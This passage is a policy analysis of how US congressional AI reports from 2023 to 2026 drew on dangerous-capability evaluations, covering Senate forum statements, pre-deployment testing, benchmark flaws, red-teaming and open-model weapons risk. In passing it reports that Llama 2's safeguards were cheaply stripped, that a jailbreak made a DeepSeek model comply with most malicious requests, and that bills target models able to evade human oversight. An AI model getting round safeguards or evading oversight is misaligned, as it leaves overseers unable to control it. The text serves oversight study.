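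The sceptics offered no test results either. Ng estimated the risk that AI takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years by multiplying the chances of three steps. He put the chance that a leading system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1%, and the chance that it gains the means at less than 1%. Together these give a risk of less than 1 in 10 million. Ng said this was only an illustration of the method. The result is very sensitive to his guesses, and raising each one tenfold would give 1 in 10,000. He based his view of biological weapons on conversations with biologists, most of whom thought that building such a weapon would stay hard even with AI.

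In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained that people who predict doom offer "minimal or no data", but he cited no data himself. He also claimed, wrongly, that the AI industry had solved the "blackbox" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain how a model arrives at its answers. Among the other forum participants, Kaplan called working out the internal mechanisms of models "a very difficult problem", and Russell described them as largely impossible to understand.

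*Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023) compared fears about AI to the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, still thought policymakers should prepare for AGI and suggested an institute to develop tests for it.

| Statement | Most relevant passage | Level |
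|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Safeguards on Llama 2 removed cheaply; safeguards on ChatGPT bypassed | 4 |
| Russell | Footnote to a paper on undoing Llama 2's safety training | 4, narrowly |
| Casagrande | Results of Gryphon's red-teaming and early RAND findings, with no model named | 3 |
| Kaplan | Anthropic's scaling policy and research methods | 3 |
| Bourgon | Companies should have to test for dangerous capabilities | 2 |
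| Mądry | OpenAI's planned tests in four risk areas | 2 |
| Ng | Agencies need money to quantify risks | 2 |
| Omaar | An institute should develop tests for AGI | 2 |
| Titus | Policymakers need baselines for measuring risk | 2 |
| Casado | Predictions of doom come with little data | 1 |

Bengio's single sentence about Llama 2 ranks above Casagrande's long account of his own work because level 4 requires an identified model, and Casagrande named only the developer that had first hired him. Casagrande's statement was still the most informative of the ten for a senator, and senators could have asked him in person which models he meant.

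None of the statements reaches level 5. Bengio's main recommendation was that developers of potentially catastrophic AI should have to show that it is safe before fully training and deploying it. His main argument for this, that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow its developers' intentions, does not depend on the Llama 2 finding.

### What the roadmap's summary dropped

According to the roadmap's summary of the eighth forum, participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" about catastrophic and existential risks. This is accurate but understates the disagreement. Bourgon wrote that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before learning how to align it with human interests, while Ng saw no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. The summary reduces these positions to "quite concerned" and "very optimistic" and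 omits the reasons for both.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also reports agreement on the need for more research, "including standard baselines for risk assessment". Titus had made a similar request in writing, although someone else may have said something similar in the room. The senators recorded that a comparison was missing, but not the red-teaming results that had made people want one, so their summary does not show that anyone had tested a chatbot for help with biological weapons.

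The summary also includes the argument that senators should keep working on AI's existing harms, partly because this would lay the groundwork for dealing with long-term risks. Janet Haven made a version of this argument at the forum. Data & Society (2023), the research institute she directs, reported her view that the best way to address theoretical future risks is to address how AI harms Americans now. The summary does not mention weapons, hacking or deception, and refers only to "severe harm" and "doomsday scenarios".

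The summary also omits the main policy dispute. Bengio and Russell wanted to put the burden of proof on developers, as governments do with medicines. Ng opposed regulating large AI models, which he compared to regulating powerful electric motors, and wanted rules for particular uses instead. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the senators do acknowledge that experts had proposed some rules based on computing power and others based on use.

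These omissions weren't all due to lack of space, since the summary of the second forum includes the funding that participants supported: $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026 onwards. All the attendees had agreed on those figures. The senators were looking for consensus, and 17 people could not have agreed on one contractor's findings about unnamed models. The roadmap's appendix links to the written statements, so a determined reader could still find Casagrande's results.

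### The dispute over closed doors

Schumer thought privacy made for better conversations. A week before the second forum, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight*, he described the first as "candid, unvarnished, direct". The working group wanted people who rarely talk to each other to challenge one another's views. At a hearing, senators typically question witnesses in turns of a few minutes, and much of what they say is meant for the cameras. In a closed room, Ng and Bengio could argue with each other directly.

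Another reason for privacy is that publishing detailed results from weapons testing can help an attacker. Casagrande described his statement as a summary of what he could share publicly, so he may have been able to say more in person. But the forum wasn't secure, since the audience included competing companies, investors and advocacy groups. The classified briefing would have been a better place for anything sensitive.

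Some senators objected from the start. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from the first forum and asked why Congress would take advice from the biggest technology companies and then shut out the public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it was wrong to let tech billionaires lobby Congress behind closed doors.

The more serious problem for test evidence is that outsiders couldn't correct mistakes. Casado's claim about black boxes is public only because he put it in writing, and there is no way to know whether anyone challenged it on the day. Harris's claim reached the public second-hand, without the details another researcher would need to check it. By contrast, Amodei gave his July warning about biological weapons at an open hearing, where reporters and other researchers could hear exactly what he said. The senators could have kept the candor and avoided much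 of this problem by publishing transcripts a few months later, with any dangerous details removed.

Even transcripts of the forums would not have captured everything that participants told the senators who wrote the roadmap, because some participants also had contact with Senator Young elsewhere. Titus sat with Young on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. Casado (2024) interviewed Young at an Andreessen Horowitz event and published the conversation, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*, in March, about ten weeks before the roadmap came out.

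## What the Senate roadmap says about dangerous capabilities

The four senators' May 2024 roadmap contains no test findings in its 28 pages of text. It also cites no system cards, names no frontier models and has no source notes. OpenAI and Anthropic appear only in the list of forum participants. The senators use the term "frontier AI models" once, when they say they want defense, energy and intelligence officials to help developers stop their models from leaking classified information.

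The senators wanted testing, and the phrase "testing and evaluation" occurs seven times in the policy text, in passages on government purchasing, high-risk uses and AI risk. But of the main dangers that developers had been testing for, only weapons get their own passage. The senators treat hacking as something the United States should do better with AI's help, and deception as fraud against the elderly and veterans. They never mention models that help criminals break into networks or that deceive their overseers.

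### The chapter on AI risks

The chapter "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" is less than two pages long. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group begins by encouraging companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". The senators base this advice on insights from forum experts but don't name the experts or describe the insights. They also don't name a standard, so a company could comply by meeting one it helped write.

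The Senate roadmap then considers how the law might decide which AI systems need the most scrutiny. Forum participants had proposed basing rules on how people use a model or on its size, measured by computing power or the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). The senators preferred to focus on capabilities, meaning what a model can do. A rule based on computing power would cover harmless large models and miss a small model with a dangerous skill. A rule based on use might cover a hospital's diagnostic tool but not a general chatbot that could help someone grow a pathogen. A capability rule would cover that chatbot whatever its size, but someone would first have to measure what it could do.

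Rules based on what an AI system can do therefore depend on test findings. The senators seem to have recognized this, because they wanted the rules to follow "the latest available research on AI capabilities" and change with it. This is the closest they come to making the law depend on test findings, but it is only level 2 on the five-level scale because they cite none of that research.

To develop better tests, the Senate roadmap asks committees to support red-teaming, sandboxes and testbeds (controlled environments for trying out a system), commercial auditing standards, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. None of these methods can measure uplift on its own, because that requires a comparison group. The roadmap could also have included controlled experiments, based on RAND's January report.

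The senators also recognized that tests can fall short. Where testing can't measure a capability directly, they suggest that committees look for "proxy metrics" to use in the meantime, meaning things that are easier to measure and tend to rise with the capability. Computing power is an obvious candidate, so committees could temporarily use the approach the senators had passed over. The published experiments support the senators' caution. OpenAI compared groups of only 25 people, so a law that applied only after a statistically significant result might not have applied for years.

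Two other requests in the chapter remained relevant for longer. The senators want committees to develop a framework that specifies "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", which is testing before a model's release. They also want committees to explore whether AI needs its own Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a body through which companies exchange warnings about threats with each other and the government. Miller and colleagues, who summarized the roadmap on the day it came out, included the ISAC but left out the pre-deployment clause. The clause is easy to overlook because testing would become a requirement only after a committee wrote the framework and Congress passed a law that used it.

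### Bioweapons, AGI and secret models

The senators say that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons", which is a level 1 claim. They could have been more precise by adding that two experiments had found no statistically significant effect and that both were too small to rule one out. Instead they refer committees to the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the biotechnology commission on which Young sat. This reference only narrowly qualifies as level 3, because they don't identify a particular recommendation. The AI commission published its final report in 2021, two years before GPT-4, so it can't have drawn on tests of the models that worried people in 2024.

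The roadmap acknowledges that AGI has no widely accepted definition and no agreed threshold for when someone has achieved it. It asks committees to define AGI with the help of experts, estimate its likelihood and risk, and base policy on that analysis. Schumer had asked the eighth forum for something similar when he collected estimates of p(doom). The roadmap gives the committees no evidence to start from. The request is level 1 because the analysis need not involve testing a model.

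The senators also ask for two frameworks for deciding whether to restrict powerful AI systems. One would cover "when, or if" to put export controls on them, and the other would cover when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The senators suggest Restricted Data, the Energy Department's category for nuclear weapons secrets, as a possible approach to classification. Information in that category is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. If Congress treated AI the same way, a company could create a state secret by training a model. Someone would first have to test the model and show that it was that dangerous, and the government would presumably keep the results secret too.

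The senators support testing most firmly in their list of spending priorities. They want funding for testing infrastructure at NIST and for its AI Safety Institute. Under defense, they support funding for "testbeds and model evaluation tools" at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons. They also want several departments funded to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats that AI makes worse. NNSA staff can check a chatbot's answers against classified weapons knowledge, which most company testers can't do. The senators don't specify an amount for any of these items, and their $32 billion target doesn't cover the defense items.

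| Passage | Pages | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Fund testing at NIST, the AI Safety Institute and NNSA | 6–7 | 2 |
| Companies should test their systems and hold back those that fall short | 16 | 2 |
| Rules should follow research on capabilities | 16 | 2 |
| Committees should specify when to require pre-deployment evaluation | 17 | 2 |
| Committees should explore proxy metrics | 17 | 2 |
| Committees should explore an ISAC for AI | 17 | 1 |
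| AI could increase the risk from bioweapons | 19 | 1 |
| Committees should consider two commissions' advice on bioweapons | 19 | 3, narrowly |
| Committees should define AGI and assess its risk | 19 | 1 |
| Committees should decide when to control or classify powerful systems | 19–20 | 1 |

### Turning the pre-deployment clause into law

If a Senate committee had taken up the pre-deployment clause, its staff might have started with a simple rule based on a test score. In this invented example, a developer must let the government evaluate a model before release if the model solves at least 10% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises.

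The rule seems circular because it uses a test to decide whether to require a test. Staff could avoid this by using the exercises as a quick screen and requiring the full evaluation only for models that reach 10%. They would still need a proxy, such as computing power, to decide which models to screen. Otherwise, the law would apply to student projects.

They would also need to specify the number of attempts. A model with an independent 1% chance of solving each exercise on each attempt would solve 9.6% of the exercises on average if given ten attempts per exercise, and 11.4% if given twelve. The same model would therefore tend to fall below the line with ten attempts and above it with twelve. OpenAI went from ten attempts to twelve between the GPT-4o and o1 system cards.

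Chance also affects the result. If the screen has 100 exercises, a model with a true success rate of 8% has a 28% chance of solving ten or more, triggering an unnecessary evaluation. A model with a true rate of 12% has a 23% chance of solving fewer than ten and missing an evaluation it should get. More exercises would reduce both errors but raise the cost.

A developer could also stay below 10% by putting little effort into the test. METR's first setup made o1 look worse than a model already on the market, even though METR had no reason to want a low score. The committee would have to decide who runs the screen, which tools the model gets, whether its safeguards are on, and whether the tested version must be the one the public will use. It would also need to define release, because a company might let its own staff or a few partners use a model for months before selling it.

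The hardest part would be justifying a threshold of 10%. None of the 2023 and 2024 results from OpenAI, RAND or METR links a score to an amount of real-world damage. A committee could still choose a number, but it would be guessing how much that number improved safety. It would then have to decide what happens after a bad result, since requiring an evaluation doesn't by itself stop anyone from releasing the model.

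### Whether evaluators influenced the text

Nothing in the roadmap depends on a test finding. The senators could have written the sentence about bioweapons before anyone had tested a chatbot, and the support they state for their recommendations does not rely on any experiment from the previous two years.

The roadmap's focus on capabilities suggests that evaluators had some influence. Someone who knew only the argument over a model's size or use would probably not have written about proxy metrics, or about tests that fail to measure a capability directly. Mądry had urged the eighth forum to rely on measurements, and Kaplan had described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The senators also asked the executive branch to share with Congress "the results from any AI-related studies", which suggests they thought results mattered.

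But the capability language could have come from elsewhere. Biden's executive order had already required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government, including any on biological weapons, so Senate staff could have taken the language from there. A capability rule was also politically convenient because nobody could yet predict which models it would cover, so the senators could postpone the forum's dispute over regulating large models.

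Most likely, evaluators helped convince the senators that someone should measure capabilities, but the measurements themselves had little effect on the text. An earlier draft of the chapter, or an aide's account of how the capability language got in, would be better evidence than the final wording.

### The evaluation framework after 2024

More than two years later, Congress was still debating whether to require pre-deployment evaluation. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed this among the questions members might consider.

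By then President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier AI. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

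This settles some of the questions in the invented example by assigning them to the National Security Agency. But it covers only hacking, so a model that helped with pathogens but was poor at hacking wouldn't be covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order doesn't mention sharing them with Congress, which the roadmap had called for. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI companies had received draft standards by late July but that no draft was public.

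That June, the administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the decision. In 2024, the senators had requested an export-control framework meant for cases like this.

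Several bills in Congress would go further than Trump's order. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced one in July 2026 to set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. In the House, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would base companies' duties on what their systems can do and require frontier developers to submit to review by independent organizations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Another House bill, described in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would have the Commerce Department choose the capability thresholds, a difficult decision that Trump's order also leaves to an agency.

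Senate leaders also discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Two weeks later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that there would be no committee action before the November election. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

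Democrats then won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, and that Senate Democrats had re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. He is therefore set to lead the majority again in January 2027, and the question his working group gave the committees is still open.

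### The information-sharing center

The senators had asked whether AI needed its own information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The idea progressed further than the work of setting one up. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI threats (CISA, 2025). That July, Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. The information technology industry's existing center, IT-ISAC, objected in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that centers like itself could do the job.

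In February 2026 a CISA official still had no completion date for the federal center and described an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A private organization based at Kennedy Space Center, separate from the body the White House had ordered, had started using the name AI-ISAC, as it announced in EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

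The nearest working equivalent is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House created in July 2026 under Trump's order. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how companies and agencies use it to confirm and patch software flaws that AI models have found. The senators had wanted a center with the broader job of helping to monitor AI risks. A developer whose model had found a flaw in hospital software could report it to Gold Eagle, but Gold Eagle would be the wrong place to report that the model gave good advice on growing a pathogen.

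In November a White House task force discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Geller (2026) pointed out in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was not a member. The 2015 law that legally protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

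### The definition of AGI

The request to define AGI and assess its risks has led to less visible follow-up. In September 2026, 28 months after the roadmap, Senator Rand Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. He was objecting to a bill by John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, that would require advanced AI models to have an emergency off switch. Kennedy rejected the proposal because he thought another study could delay action, according to the Anews article *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

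Legislators may need a definition of AGI less than the senators expected. Trump's order depends on a model's hacking skill, and Moran's bill covers specific abilities such as evading human oversight, so an agency could apply either without deciding whether a model was AGI. Thresholds for single capabilities are also easier to test, but they don't show how likely AGI is or how dangerous it would be, which the senators also asked.

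Official vocabulary has since become less precise. In October 2026, MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reported that Trump had told the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence" in its documents. Researchers generally use that term for systems far more capable than people, which would be well beyond AGI, but federal officials now use it for the AI they already have.

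## What the House report says about testing AI systems

The House task force examined how good existing tests of AI systems are, a question the senators had mostly left to committees. It concluded that many evaluations "lack rigorous scientific methodologies" ("Research on AI Evaluations and Testing", pages 64 to 66 of its report). It wanted more research to improve them, partly because it expected better evaluation to persuade more people to use AI.

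The passage is about test methods and cites research on them, which puts it at level 3 on the five-level scale. The House report may contain test findings outside these three pages, since its 15 chapters also cover weapons and open models.

Published accounts disagree about the number of recommendations because the report itself gives 85 on page iii and 89 on page v. They also disagree about its length, possibly because some include the pages numbered in Roman numerals and others go by the last page number.

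### Benchmarks, experts and monitoring

The task force began with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work the task force cites, created MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and virology. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. In March 2023, OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4.

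Benchmarks cost little to run and make models easy to compare, but a model may have seen the questions in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions and has memorized the answers to 50 of the 200 questions on a test. It will get those 50 right and about 90 of the other 150, for a score of 70%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the task force also cites, drew attention to a starker case in 2023. GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy programming problems published before its training data ended, and none of ten recent ones.

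The answer key can also be wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A high score on those questions would be weak evidence that a model could help someone work with a virus.

The next method in the passage is expert review, which can be used for answers that don't fit a multiple-choice test. But experts disagree, and their scores depend on how they work together. In RAND's experiment on attack plans, group discussion lowered the scores by more than half a point on a nine-point scale.

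Monitoring a system after its release can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. It works best when failures are frequent, visible and easy to correct. The owner of a billing system that misreads one invoice in a hundred will soon find out and can refund the customers. But if a chatbot helps one person in a million plan an attack, the developer may not notice until after the attack.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress and appears in the task force's notes, reported in October 2024 that commercial developers used similar practices, namely benchmarks, multidisciplinary review teams and red-teaming. The task force's list was therefore a fair description of what companies did, although it didn't show what the companies had found.

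### The objection to red-teaming

The task force's claim that red-teaming requires developers to know all of a system's risks beforehand is harder to defend. It is roughly true of one kind of red-teaming, in which testers write their questions in advance. To test whether chatbots would help with biological weapons, for example, staff at Gryphon Scientific wrote several dozen questions. Those questions could not have revealed that a model was good at hacking.

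But red-teamers can also explore. A developer might ask a chemist, a burglar-alarm engineer and a fraud investigator to each look for problems in a model. The testers need to be able to recognize a serious problem when they see one, but the developer doesn't need a complete list of risks. One of the main reasons to hire outsiders is to find risks that the developer missed.

It would be more accurate to say that red-teaming can't show that a system is safe. If ten experts find no problems, an eleventh still might, especially in a field that none of the ten knows. This is true no matter how many risks the developer listed at the start.

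The task force cites *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, published with the research institute Data & Society. The brief recommends using red-teaming alongside other tools, such as outside audits and impact assessments. That recommendation supports the task force's caution, but it doesn't depend on developers knowing every risk in advance.

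### Whether evaluations lacked rigor

The report's broader judgment that many evaluations lacked rigor was well founded. John Burden, whom the report also cites, argued in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) that the usual methods were fundamentally inadequate. He wanted AI researchers to learn from the cognitive sciences, which have long assessed intelligence in people and other animals.

The o1 system card, published twelve days before the House report, describes how METR reversed its verdict on the model after improving its test setup. If the task force had included this result, the passage would have reached level 4 and shown readers how much a weak method can change a conclusion.

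Weak test methods can understate or overstate what an AI system can do. An evaluator who puts little effort into a test may miss a dangerous ability, while one who counts every plausible-sounding answer as a success may report an ability that isn't there. Legislators who read that evaluations lack rigor therefore have reason to trust both alarming and reassuring results less, though how much less depends on the test. The RAND and OpenAI experiments, for example, were small but well designed.

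Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) reach a similar verdict, calling evaluation practices "strikingly thin" and criticizing the reliance on static benchmarks, companies' internal demonstrations and short-term tests. The task force asked for more research, but Ho and colleagues argue that the government can start evaluating AI more rigorously before researchers have perfected the methods, because existing law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already provides the authority.

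### Testing as a route to adoption

The task force found that better evaluation "will help advance adoption". For example, a hospital considering an AI system that reads X-rays needs to know how often it misses a tumor, and whether it works as well on the hospital's own patients as on the developer's. Without a test it trusts, the hospital may refuse a good system or buy a bad one.

Testing for dangerous capabilities has a different purpose, and the same score can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a new model answers 90% of a set of virology questions correctly, up from 70% for its predecessor. That result gives a hospital laboratory a reason to buy the model, but it gives an official worried about biological weapons a reason to look more closely before release. The test may be equally rigorous in both cases, but "will help advance adoption" describes only the hospital's use of it.

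The next recommendation, which begins on page 74, is to research evaluation further and standardize it. It is at level 2 because it calls for better testing but isn't based on a test result. It could still help in assessing dangerous capabilities. With a standard method, a reader could have told how much of o1's gain over GPT-4o on hacking exercises came from the model and how much from OpenAI's changes to the test.

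Standards also have a drawback. Once everyone uses the same public questions, developers can train their models to do well on them, deliberately or by accident. An evaluator can keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them for errors. A standard would avoid some of this difficulty if it specified how to run and report a test but let evaluators replace the questions.

People with different priorities could welcome the same recommendation. One of the fifteen reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected praised "industry-led testing and metrics" and agreed that current evaluations often lack rigor. The Center for AI Policy, which works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the call for investment in "AI standards, evaluations, and research".

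More research would serve both groups, but they may disagree about what to do with a bad result. A company that leads the development of a test may still object if the government uses it to delay a release. The task force could support the research without settling that dispute.

The official announcement, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024), includes a statement attributing the report to "conversations with experts, extensive research, and analysis among Task Force members". Those experts may have included evaluators, but the statement doesn't identify them or include what they said, so we can't tell from it whether the task force heard test results and left them out.

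### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST was the federal body best placed to carry out this research. The Biden administration had created it in 2023, but no law made it permanent. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release.

Obernolte had already introduced a bill in September 2024 to give this work a basis in law. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have set up a center at NIST for research on evaluating AI systems. Its title used "reliability" where the existing institute's name used "safety". Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended.

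In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He dropped "safety" from the name and complained that censorship and regulations had been used "under the guise of national security". But he kept much of the testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, particularly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems.

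Trump's AI Action Plan, published the following month, came closer to the House task force's approach. It described evaluations as a way to measure AI systems' performance and reliability, and called for more work on the science of testing. It also gave CAISI a role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The administration had separated these two purposes, which the task force's finding about adoption left unclear, though it gave CAISI work on both.

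A future congressional report could cite results like those CAISI published in September 2025 from its tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. These tests measured how well the safeguards worked, not uplift.

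By late 2026, the National Security Agency, not CAISI, was responsible for deciding which models' hacking abilities were dangerous enough to qualify them for the government's pre-release program. The agency's benchmark is classified, which may keep developers from training their models on the questions but also prevents outside researchers from checking it for the weaknesses the House task force complained about.

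## How the House report judges open models and weapons risks

The House task force judged the evidence most directly in its chapter on open models, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download and run. It found "currently limited evidence that open models should be restricted" ("Open and Closed Systems", pages 155 to 161 of its report). The task force named no model and cited no test result in this finding, so the finding on its own does not reach level 4 on the five-level scale.

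The House report's phrase "limited evidence" fairly described the research published by December 2024. The two uplift experiments had found no statistically significant effect, and neither had tested an open model stripped of its safeguards. But the phrase could mean either that researchers had looked hard and found little or that they had hardly looked, and the second was closer to the truth for open models and weapons.

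The task force wanted Congress to focus on "demonstrable harms and physical threats" and to evaluate CBRN threats. Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) adds that members wanted the risks of open models monitored and warned against undue burdens on developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". The value of testing under this standard depends on whether it can demonstrate a risk before anyone gets hurt.

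### The Commerce Department's two-sided verdict

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had reviewed the same question five months earlier, on President Biden's orders. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether restrictions were warranted or to rule out that they ever would be. The agency relied largely on 332 public comments and consultations with experts, so it was assessing evidence that others had produced.

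Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and had advised the task force, welcomed the House finding and said it echoed NTIA's. The House finding matches the first half of NTIA's more clearly than the second, although the word "currently" and the call for monitoring leave room for a different conclusion later. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told Fortune (2024) that his agency's report was "a more balanced view" than the previous year's talk of overly powerful AI.

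NTIA was inconsistent about weapons risks within a single page. It first called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines unclear. It then stated flatly that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet, before warning that earlier evaluations might not cover every open model. The RAND and OpenAI experiments support "unclear" better than "no uplift", because neither could rule out a moderate effect.

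### The argument in premises

The case for leaving open models alone runs roughly as follows:

1. Open models bring benefits.
2. The government should restrict them only on evidence that they add to the harm people can already do.
3. That evidence is limited.
4. So the government should monitor open models and not restrict them.

NTIA gives good reasons to accept the first premise. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer, and academics can study a model without working for the company that built it. But NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because training one still takes enormous computing power. It expected more competition among companies that build products on those models. It could not say whether open models' benefits outweighed their risks. The task force was more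 confident and found that open models "encourage innovation and competition". The task force may therefore have asked for less evidence of benefit than of harm.

The second premise puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Bengio and Russell had argued for the opposite at the eighth Insight Forum. The premise also depends on what counts as added harm. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from search engines and smaller AI models, and the risk from open models already in circulation.

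The last condition makes sense for a single decision, because blocking a new model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of laptops. But it can let risk build up over a series of releases. If ten open models come out one after another, and each raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure by 2 percentage points over the one before, no single release adds much, but after the tenth that chance is 20 points higher than it was before the first. NTIA seems to have seen the problem, since it cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another.

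The third premise was true of weapons, but it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain open model helps attackers. If nobody tests the model, that estimate shouldn't change, and a null result from a small experiment like OpenAI's should barely lower it. But if a test would catch real help 90% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 10%. A legislator could say there was "limited evidence" of harm in all three cases, but only the last provides good evidence of no harm.

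The premise was weaker for risks other than weapons. NTIA reported that people were using open models to make sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images of adults. Most of the models involved were too small to fall under the executive order's definition, which starts at tens of billions of parameters. NTIA also mentioned that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login credentials.

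Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on the government being able to monitor the risks. NTIA admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to track and respond to many of them. It wanted officials to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy put this gap at about a year and a half, Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, and Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

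### Whether a test can demonstrate harm

"Demonstrable harm" could mean harm that has already happened and can be proven. A test before release could never meet that standard, because nobody has used the model yet. The phrase could also mean a danger that can be shown to be real, in which case a good experiment might be enough. The wording "clear, demonstrable risk" fits the second reading better, because a risk can be demonstrated before any harm occurs.

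A convincing test of an open model must measure uplift with the safeguards removed, as in the experiment that could have settled the argument over Llama 2. Ideally it would also cover laboratory work, since NTIA observed that learning how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part of making one.

The task force's recommendation on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats is level 2 by the same reasoning, because it asks for an evaluation. That evaluation would partly fill the gap identified in the finding about limited evidence. To be useful, it would need to treat the four kinds of threat separately, as NTIA advised. Someone who learns from a model how to enrich uranium still needs the uranium, whereas someone working with a pathogen may be able to order much of the equipment.

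NTIA went further than the task force's standard by sketching how a test result could lead to action. In its example, experts would first red-team open and closed models to find out who could use one to make a particular weapon. They would then establish how hard the materials were to get. A grid combines the two answers:

| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
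|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light rules | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
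| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Each cell shows what the government might restrict. "Models" means access to open weights and certain closed models. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on further training of closed models through their developers' services.

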